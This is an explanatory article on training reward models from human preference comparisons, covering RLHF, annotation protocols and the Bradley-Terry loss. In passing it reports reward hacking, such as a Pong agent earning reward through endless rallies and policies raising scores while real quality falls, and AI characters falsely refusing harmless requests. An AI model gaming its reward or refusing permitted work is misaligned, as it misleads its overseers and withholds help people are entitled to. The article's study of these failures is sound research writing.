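# Building a Reward Model from Human Preference Annotations

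## What a reward model is and why it is trained on human judgments

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which predicts how much people would favour the response. The prompt is whatever a user writes to a text assistant, along with any earlier conversation, and the response is one answer from the assistant. Developers first train the reward model on the judgments of annotators, people they pay to judge responses under written guidelines. They then use its scores to train the assistant to write more of what people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

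*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes two responses to a prompt asking for a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job. The first expresses sympathy, separates the friend's worth from his employment and ends with an offer of coffee that week. The second is breezier and tells him that the company didn't deserve him, that everything happens for a reason and that he shouldn't stress. The accompanying human critique faults the second response for playing down the friend's pain. Most readers could choose between the two in seconds, but writing down the rule behind their choice is much harder. A formula that counted sympathetic words would favour a message with "sorry" in every line, and one that rewarded cheerfulness would pick the wrong message here, though it might pick the right one for a friend who had just failed a driving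 test.

Researchers have tried formulas anyway. For summaries, they usually used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained some models to maximize ROUGE and others to maximize a reward model's score. People judged the second group's summaries to be better.

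Another way to work without a formula is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses and the model learns to imitate them. Developers usually do this first, but it has limits. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the imitation objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly odd synonym, and that it trains the model to reproduce weak examples along with good ones. Imitation also requires someone who can do the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. They asked for comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent absolute scores.

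### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call the model a policy in this role, and they write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The starting policy has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Annotators compare its responses, and the developer fits a reward model $r(x, y)$ to the comparisons. A training loop then runs without the annotators. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

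Training a policy requires far more scores than people could practically provide. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained policies to continue stories in a given style. Each run used two million sampled responses, and 5,000 human comparisons, one for every 400 responses, were enough to build the reward model that scored them.

The adjustment is easiest to follow in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used to train a family of reasoning models at the chip maker NVIDIA. Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6. The algorithm subtracts the average, 3, and divides by the standard deviation, about 1.87, which gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. It then raises the probability of each token (a word or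 piece of a word) in the last response, lowers it for the first two and makes no adjustment for the third. Only score differences within the group matter, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt on which every response earns the same score.

A policy that chases the score alone can drift a long way from sensible text. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

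Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a response is ten times as likely under the new policy as under the starting policy, the logarithm is 2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the response loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the new policy's responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones.

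It's possible to write down the policy that makes the best trade between score and penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The result of this expression depends heavily on $\beta$. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

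Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. On less familiar text the scores are unreliable, and training the policy can raise them while the quality people see falls (overoptimization). In the story experiments, where annotators judged only style, Ziegler's team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

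Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA removed the KL term from all their reinforcement learning, including the stage that used a reward model. Unfamiliar text was still a problem, though. When they introduced prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, misleading scores often made training unstable or even caused it to collapse, so they drew the prompts from that data. They also found that larger reward models worked better on unfamiliar responses.

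The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning. The developer draws N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires generating N times as many responses. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar method for preparing a large open model's training conversations. NVIDIA sampled several responses per prompt from another developer's model, GLM-5, used a reward model to pick the best, and used the results for supervised fine-tuning.

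Reward hacking is earning a high score through a feature that does not make the response better. In an early case from Christiano and colleagues, an agent learned to play Pong from a reward model that received no new human judgments during training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies.

Developers can also skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents a method, DPO, that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Each pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one.

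### From backflips to chat assistants

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that independently proposed learning from pairwise preferences in 2011. Christiano's team scaled it up to deep neural networks in 2017. Their annotators watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. With 700 such choices, simulated robots nearly matched robots that had learned from the true reward. The researchers also trained a robot to do a backflip, a task with no available reward function, by making 900 choices themselves in less than an hour. Two years later, Ziegler's team applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. It worked well for style, where people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time, but less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons,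 the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to ones that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the reward model had accurately learned a preference for copying that the researchers did not want.

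Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries in 2020 with larger models and much closer supervision of the annotators. People preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on human feedback, to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained by imitation alone. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, but controlling for length lowered the preference rate by only about five percentage points. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summarization to almost anything that OpenAI's customers typed. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were trained with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning, a pattern that later assistants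 followed. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The paper describes InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and the researchers themselves.

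### Where human preference still counts in 2026

Where a program can check an answer, developers now use it instead of a reward model to produce the score. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA scored mathematics with fast symbolic rules, scored code by running it, and kept the reward model for general alignment and creative writing. They removed mathematics and competitive programming from the prompts for RLHF because the reward model scored those answers less reliably than the checkers did. In an early run that included mathematics, the trained model's score on AIME, a 2025 competition test, fell by 2%. By November 2026, reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks was a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually for an AI judge to apply.

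Human preference is still used for tasks with no answer key, such as open-ended conversation, tone, role-play, creative writing, long reports, and questions of what is appropriate in a social setting. Developers train for these tasks in different ways. NVIDIA kept a separate RLHF stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) but replaced the scalar reward model used in the earlier Nemotron-Cascade, which output only a number and learned from 82,000 preference pairs. The new reward model is generative, meaning that it is a language model that first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses and then scores and ranks them. It still learned from human judgments, which came from HelpSteer3, a collection of annotated response pairs.

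DeepSeek went further and dropped scalar reward models altogether, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to check, it wrote rubrics and used the policy itself as the generative reward model, training it to judge and write together. DeepSeek says this gave better results with only a minimal set of varied human annotations. This approach needs much less human judgment, but still requires some.

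Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges could replace human judgments of writing entirely. In *R2-Write* (2026), three human experts reviewed the scores and reasons that AI judges had given on 100 writing and report tasks, and agreed with about 90% of them. But the experts saw each verdict before giving their own, and it's easier to accept a plausible verdict than to reach it independently. In a harder test, the judge has to pick which of two pieces of writing people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. On a benchmark of this kind, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 61.0% for Claude 4 Opus, 57.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 56.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 63.2% for the paper's own rubric-based system. The first three are 2025 models, and current ones may well do better.

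Training on human choices seems to help a good deal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a creative-writing judge trained on readers' votes agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. The stories differ from those in the other benchmark, so the gap between 79% and 61% is only a rough guide to how much the training helps. A correct choice also does not guarantee a sound reason. When Wang and colleagues at Alibaba compared AI judges' critiques with human ones, they found that even strong models gave flawed critiques in 20–30% of cases where they picked the right response.

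Rubrics don't remove the need for human preference either, because someone has to decide what goes in them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes a new rubric for each research question. In training, the model earns a reward when its rubric ranks the report annotators preferred above the one they rejected. Two other rewards cover the rubric's format and general quality, but only this one is based directly on people's comparisons of reports.

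The case for asking people is strongest where their opinions partly determine the right answer. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that read a user's email, calendar and files and send messages on the user's behalf. Whether a message reveals too much depends on who receives it and what the people involved expect, but earlier training methods only searched the message for forbidden strings. The study collected judgments with written explanations from 599 annotators on 1,350 pairs of responses. An AI judge became more reliable when it could read annotators' explanations for other responses to the same prompt. Small models trained on this judge's scores came closer to people's privacy norms, in some cases closer than models trained with a generative reward model fitted to the same annotations.

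## How pairwise ratings are collected

Developers publish little about how they collect preference pairs. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls this one of the method's most opaque parts and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent open collections of human preferences. With *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 pairs and the annotators' full guidelines, so readers can follow a pair from prompt to label and see where other developers' processes differ.

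### From prompt to label

The prompts for HelpSteer3's pairs come from WildChat-1M and ShareGPT, two public collections of requests that people typed to chatbots. The researchers sampled them to cover many topics and languages. OpenAI had no comparable supply when it began InstructGPT, because few people sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had annotators write the first prompts, used these to help train early models, and then collected what customers typed to those models. Of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, customers wrote 26,584 and annotators wrote 6,623.

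HelpSteer3 annotators can also reject a prompt. Under the guidelines, they skip requests that contain real personal data, depend on events after July 2024, ask for medical, legal or financial advice, or seek unsafe content, even if it is for a novel. A reward model trained only on this dataset therefore has almost no direct evidence about how to answer questions about symptoms or stocks.

Each prompt then needs two responses. HelpSteer3's responses came from 17 models, and two different models answered each prompt. In longer conversations, the researchers also had these models rewrite the assistant's earlier turns, to keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta deployed several versions of its own models after each round of training, some of them stronger at particular skills such as code, and took the two responses from different versions.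 The 64,832 comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues include summaries from current and earlier policies, from best-of-N sampling and from the Reddit users who wrote the original posts. The researchers say they had no systematic plan for choosing among these sources.

Lambert advises developers to collect judgments on responses from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because each model writes differently. Most people who use an open dataset are training a model that isn't closely related to the ones that produced its responses. HelpSteer3's responses, for example, come from models that were popular in August 2024, and a 2026 model probably makes different mistakes.

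Annotators who know which model wrote a response may judge the model's reputation instead of the text. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* removed model names, settings and anything else that could reveal the source from its research reports. Some annotators also lean towards whichever response comes first, and the remedy is to shuffle the positions separately for each pair. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) did this, as did *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), in which people compared AI answers with real ones from a discussion platform without knowing which was which. HelpSteer3's labels run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and average −0.003. This rules out a strong overall lean to one side, though individual annotators could still lean in opposite directions.

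More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions annotated HelpSteer3. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Annotators first scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and explained each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. They then chose between the two and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web to check facts but not use AI tools.

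The guidelines rank helpfulness first, followed by correctness and clarity, while length and complexity should usually only break ties. Annotators weigh the effect of mistakes instead of counting them. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. The first response wins despite having two mistakes to the other's one, because it answers the question correctly.

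How annotators are told to rank criteria shapes what the reward model learns. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness mattered most to them. They knew that the reward model had therefore learned from different priorities than the ones used to assess the result, and they left the harder question of when a model should refuse to later work.

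Stiennon's team added a step before the comparison. Annotators read each summary without seeing the Reddit post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who had already read the post would have missed.

Three to five people judged each HelpSteer3 pair independently. If any of them marked both responses as invalid, the researchers removed the pair. Otherwise, the researchers kept the three labels closest to one another, discarded the pair if those were more than two points apart, and rounded the average. For example, if four annotators gave −2, 2, 2 and 3, the researchers would drop the −2 and round the average of the rest from 2.33 to 2, meaning the second response is better. If three annotators gave −1, 1 and 1, the average of 0.33 would round to 0. The researchers would then treat the pair as a tie and leave it out of reward model training, even though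 two of the three people preferred the second response. Dropping outliers also makes the annotators appear to agree more than they did.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison and focused on training and monitoring the annotators instead. New recruits went through paid training, and only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept. After that, 10–20% of each person's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers spot disagreements and discuss them in a chat room or on video calls. To check whether standards shifted over the months, the researchers also included comparisons between the starting model's summaries and human ones in most batches. The share of wins for each side stayed roughly constant.

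Ouyang's team relied more on selection, hiring about 40 contractors through a screening test. Candidates ranked responses and flagged sensitive content, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on both tasks. Many developers now buy the whole service from a vendor. According to Lambert, vendors typically deliver data weekly for six weeks, and a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Buyers throw out more of the early batches than later ones because both sides are still working out the instructions.

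### What each form of judgment records

The simplest label is a forced choice. For the research-report pairs, at least three annotators each chose the better report, with no ties allowed, and the majority vote became the label. Every pair gets a label this way, but the label doesn't show whether the winner was much or only slightly better, or whether both reports were poor.

A tie option lets annotators record close calls, but some use it much more often than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how people judge the look of images, some annotators never declared a tie and one did so for 25.7% of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The instructions in *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual assistant, tell annotators to use ties only "sparingly" and to separate "both good" from "both bad", a distinction that a plain tie doesn't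 record. HelpSteer3 has no tie option. Its guidelines tell annotators who can't decide to slightly prefer the shorter response, so some of its slight-preference labels show only which response was shorter.

Graded labels also record how strong the preference is. Meta's annotators chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, an open dataset of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two experts and two crowdworkers. The annotators marked each preference as clear or slight and gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Stiennon's nine-point scale measured how confident the annotator was, which is a little different, since a person can be quite sure that one response is only slightly better.

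Annotators who grade the strength of their preferences may mean different things by "better". In three of HelpSteer3's four subsets, which one vendor annotated, the labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other. In the multilingual subset, which another vendor annotated, they cluster near a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. Stiennon's team accounted for differences between annotators by calculating a separate confidence threshold for each one, above which that person's labels should match the researchers' 80% of the time.

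Developers disagree about whether weak preferences are worth keeping. Meta trained on the two stronger grades and discarded the rest. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. To choose between reward models, however, they tested them only on high-confidence labels. That seems sensible, because training can average over many noisy labels, while noise in a test makes it harder to tell a good model from a bad one.

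Ranking several responses at once is more economical. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. An annotator who judged those 36 pairs separately would have to read 72 responses instead of nine. The pairs carry less information than 36 independent ones, though, because each response appears in eight of them. A ranking also hides the gaps between neighbours, and it can't show that someone would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if asked about each pair separately.

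Only absolute ratings place responses on a scale shared by all prompts. If two responses are rated 2 and 3 out of 7, one clearly wins the comparison, but only the ratings show that both are bad. Ouyang's annotators rated each response from 1 to 7 before ranking them. HelpSteer3 links its comparisons to helpfulness ratings, so "slightly better" goes with a gap of at most one point and "much better" requires a gap of at least two. The comparison in these protocols therefore partly summarizes ratings the annotator has already given.

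Annotators' written reasons record what they noticed. About half of HelpSteer3's reasons contain words about correctness, about half contain words about clarity or structure, and 31% mention length. The share that mention correctness rises to 62% for science questions. Reasons take time to write, and a reason written after the choice may not be what decided it. Most reward models also learn from the label alone. The research-report team used its reasons only for auditing. Tamber and colleagues gave the annotators' explanations to their judge and also used them to check quality. A language model flagged vague explanations, and they manually reviewed the annotators who wrote many of them.

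| Project | Responses shown | Form of the judgment | Close calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | Nine-point confidence scale | Weak labels stay in training |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 4–9 | Ranking, after a 1–7 rating of each response | Annotators may record ties, but training omits them |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 2 | Four grades, sometimes with an edit | Training omits the two weaker grades |
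| Wang, Zeng and colleagues | 2 | Six grades or "neither valid", with reasons | Training omits pairs that average out to a tie |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 2 | Forced choice, with a reason | A majority of at least three annotators decides |

### Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

The usual argument for collecting pairwise ratings is that people find it easier to compare two items than to rate each one separately. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on evaluating chatbots, gives the common reasoning. Rating requires the annotator to apply one standard consistently to every item, while a comparison involves only the two items in front of them.

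*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports that annotators judging the beauty of images agreed more when they compared them in pairs than when they scored them from 1 to 5. The correlation between each person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. This is probably because annotators used the scale differently. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. The advantage of pairs was modest, though, and judgments of beauty are especially subjective.

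The gap can disappear when the absolute question is specific. In Tamber's privacy study, the same annotators chose between two messages and marked whether each leaked sensitive information. Two annotators agreed on the choice 78.1% of the time and on the leak label 78.4% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was slightly higher on the choice, with a kappa of 0.61 against 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

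This wasn't an entirely clean test. The researchers kept only pairs on which most AI judges agreed that one message was better, which probably made choosing easier. On the other hand, annotators could see both messages when they answered the yes-or-no questions, so those answers were partly comparisons too. On a related question, whether a message left out something relevant, Tamber and colleagues say that annotators relied largely on what the other message contained.

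People seem to struggle most with rating overall quality on a numbered scale. They do much better with a definite question, such as "which of these?" or "does this one leak?". Even then, a single comparison is far from certain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The responses also differed in how an assistant used its memory of the user, which is largely a matter of taste. Still, some of the noise in preference data evidently comes from individuals changing their minds, in addition to any disagreement between people.

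### Finished conversations and live chats

Most of these protocols present a fixed prompt. For conversations, annotators can either read other people's chats or hold their own. Meta used both methods for CharacterFlywheel, a programme that produced 15 successive models for the AI characters people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls these methods static and interactive-chat annotation.

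In the static setting, annotators read a finished conversation from internal testing or real users and judge the final response or responses. In the interactive setting, they chat with the character themselves and judge its responses after every turn. Both groups see the character's name, traits and instructions. In comparison tasks, they pick the more engaging response. One of the responses may come from a pool of existing models or from an expert-designed prompt for rewriting responses. The researchers then filter the pairs, partly by differences in length and emoji count.

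Static annotation can use real users' conversations, and several people can judge the same response. But the annotator has to guess what the user wanted, a problem that Ouyang and colleagues also point out for InstructGPT. In a live chat, the annotator knows what they wanted and can see whether a response gives them anything to reply to. However, a paid annotator's conversation may not look much like a user's.

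Lambert also raises a concern, which he credits to the AI researcher John Schulman, that someone who wrote the prompt may be more inclined to reward responses that agree with them. Perhaps a different person should judge, but this is difficult in live chat because the conversation can't continue until the judgment is made.

Reward models have predicted preferences less accurately in live conversations than in static pairs. Nie and colleagues tested a model trained on all their data up to late December 2024. It picked the preferred response in 74.6% of static pairs and 65.0% of interactive ones. Earlier reward models, tested on batches collected after their training data, scored about 55–60% on static pairs and 50–55% on interactive ones. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers attributed the gap to the changeability of live conversation, but noisier labels would produce the same pattern,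 and the accuracy figures can't separate the two explanations.

Collecting ratings in a live chat also requires a rule for which response continues the conversation. According to Lambert, it is usually the one the annotator chose. When Nie's team compares two versions of a model before release, it continues with a randomly selected response instead, so that the conversation history doesn't favour the better-liked version. Llama 3's annotators compared responses at every turn of dialogues that averaged 3.8 turns, and Meta split each dialogue into one training example per turn.

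For tasks that involve tools such as a search engine, Meta had annotators compare individual messages. For example, they compared two possible search requests, and the better one went into the conversation before they compared what the model wrote about the results. A single comparison at the end would not have shown whether the model searched badly or misread the results.

A public service can collect live judgments without paying annotators. *compar:IA* (2026) describes one that the French government built because open preference data in French is scarce. Members of the public write their own prompts and vote between models. By February 2026 the service had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. The team has released conversations, votes and reactions under open licences. The voters bring real questions, but they were not trained as Stiennon's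 and Ouyang's annotators were.

### Yes-or-no questions and edits

Suppose an AI character refuses a harmless request in both of its responses, once curtly and once kindly. The annotator prefers the kind refusal, and the reward model correctly learns to score kind refusals above curt ones. But the label doesn't indicate that the character should have answered the request.

Yes-or-no questions fill this gap. Meta changed its questions for CharacterFlywheel as new problems appeared, but it always asked whether the response was a false refusal and whether it was "templated", meaning that it repeated a stock phrase or pattern. Ouyang's annotators answered a longer list for each response, including whether it invented facts, ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. The researchers had first asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but answering that took too much speculation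 about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

If both responses fail, an annotator can also write a better one. CharacterFlywheel has a separate live-chat task in which annotators mildly provoke a character to see whether it stays in role. They tag responses that break the character's description and write a replacement if both do. Llama 3's annotators could improve even the winning response, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. The edited version ranked above the original winner, which ranked above the loser, giving three comparisons instead of one. Comparing the edited response with the original is especially informative when the edit is small, because the two differ only where the annotator saw something to improve.

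## How comparisons become a score

A reward model learns from thousands of preference labels to assign a score to any response, including responses no annotator has seen. The usual method is based on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose every response to a prompt has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that one response beats another is its share of their combined strength:

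$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

If responses A, B and C have strengths 9, 3 and 2, then A beats B in 9 comparisons out of 12 (75%), B beats C in 3 out of 5 (60%), and A beats C in 9 out of 11 (about 82%).

Strengths have to be positive, while a neural network can output any number. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies his textbook, gets around this by writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives the Bradley–Terry model in its usual form:

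$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The formula can also convert a win rate into a gap, because the gap is the logarithm of the odds. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or 1.10. If B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Adding the two gaps puts A ahead of C by ln 4.5, or 1.50, which corresponds to the 82% above. The model can therefore predict how A would do against C even if nobody has compared them.

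This assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose instead that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, because the three differences would each have to be 0.41 but add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert notes that people's preferences can form such cycles when the options are complex. They also drift over time and depend on how the question is framed. Lambert treats the model as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and has remained in use.

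### The network and its loss

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model. For each token, the language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and its last layer converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the hidden state. They use the number from the end of the response, when the model has processed the whole prompt and response.

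The new layer is tiny compared with the rest of the model. The reward model for images and text in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added only 2,048 weights to a model with 2 billion parameters. Developers normally train the rest of the network too, but Li's team trained only the new weights. They also read the hidden state from an earlier layer and used no human preference labels, only web captions paired with slightly altered copies. Their largest version, with 32 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a judge on three benchmarks. This suggests that a good language model already contains much of the information a reward model needs, and that training mostly has to find the right combination of it.

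For each preference pair, the network scores both responses separately. Training then reduces this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

$y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower.

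The gradient shows how each score should change. With $\Delta$ for the gap between the chosen and rejected scores,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x, y_c)} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x, y_r)} = 1 - \sigma(\Delta)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down by equal amounts. The size of the push is the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred.

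Suppose the network scores the chosen response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is −0.3, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.43. The loss is 0.85, and its gradient with respect to each score has magnitude 0.57. If training adjusted the scores directly with a step size of 0.1, they would become 0.257 and 0.443, and the loss would fall to 0.79. But training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the same for every prompt, so it also changes the scores of similar responses to other prompts, including responses that nobody has judged.

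If the chosen response had scored 3.5 instead of 0.2, the push would have been only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. But a mislabelled pair can look just like a difficult one. When the model scores the better response far higher and the annotator clicked the wrong button, the push is close to its maximum of 1, in the wrong direction.

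The same gradient explains why the score gap ends up at the log-odds. Suppose many annotators judge A against B and 75% choose A. The average push towards a wider gap is

$$0.75\,\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big) - 0.25\,\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75 - \sigma(\Delta)$$

which reaches zero when $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.75, and the gap settles at 1.10. It would settle there whether everyone wavered or a quarter of the annotators firmly preferred B.

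Most pairs have only one label, however, so no opposing label limits the gap, and the model can always lower the loss a little more by widening it. A large network that sees the same pairs repeatedly can do this by memorizing them, which doesn't help with new pairs. Developers therefore usually train for a single epoch, or one pass through the data. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on an earlier generation of Meta's chat models, found that longer training could lead to this kind of overfitting.

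### Scores have no fixed zero

Adding 5 to the scores of both responses doesn't change the gap between them, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the added constant could be different for every prompt. A poem that scores 2 may therefore be worse than a recipe, written for a different prompt, that scores −4. Li and colleagues point out that the same score can also mean different things in different versions of a reward model.

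In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model at NVIDIA whose scores on one benchmark ran from −33.50 to 2.654. They advise comparing a score only with those of other responses to the same prompt. A developer can use such a model to keep the best of ten responses, but a rule such as "keep everything above 1" could accept poor answers to some prompts and reject excellent answers to others.

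Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt usually doesn't affect reinforcement learning. GRPO subtracts the average score of a prompt's responses, which removes the constant. The constant also doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty, because it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor.

The score's arbitrary zero point matters when developers combine the score with their own rules. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues wanted to penalize responses that slipped into another language when the prompt was entirely in English. No fixed number was certain to count as low, so they gave such a response the lowest score in its batch minus 10. Before reinforcement learning on InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted all the reward model's scores by one constant so that answers written by annotators averaged zero. This shift did not make scores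 comparable across prompts.

In practice, scores may still be roughly comparable across prompts, because the same network produces all of them. Meta tested this for *Llama 2* by having three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale. The reward models' scores followed the ratings well, and the team concluded that a score could measure the quality of a single answer. But the loss doesn't guarantee this, so each new reward model needs to be checked separately.

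Another approach is to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that training on these comparisons produced better reward models than training on same-prompt pairs. The gain was large when the responses to each prompt were too similar. However, these tests used an existing reward model instead of human judges, and people may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a decent limerick and a decent summary.

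### Held-out accuracy

The standard way to check a reward model is to measure its accuracy on preference pairs set aside before training. This held-out accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model scores the preferred response higher. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an error rate, the share of pairs on which the preferred response scores lower or the same.

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. A model that scores the preferred response 0.01 higher than the other has the same accuracy as one that scores it 3 higher. The loss does depend on the gap, and on the same pairs it is 0.69 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

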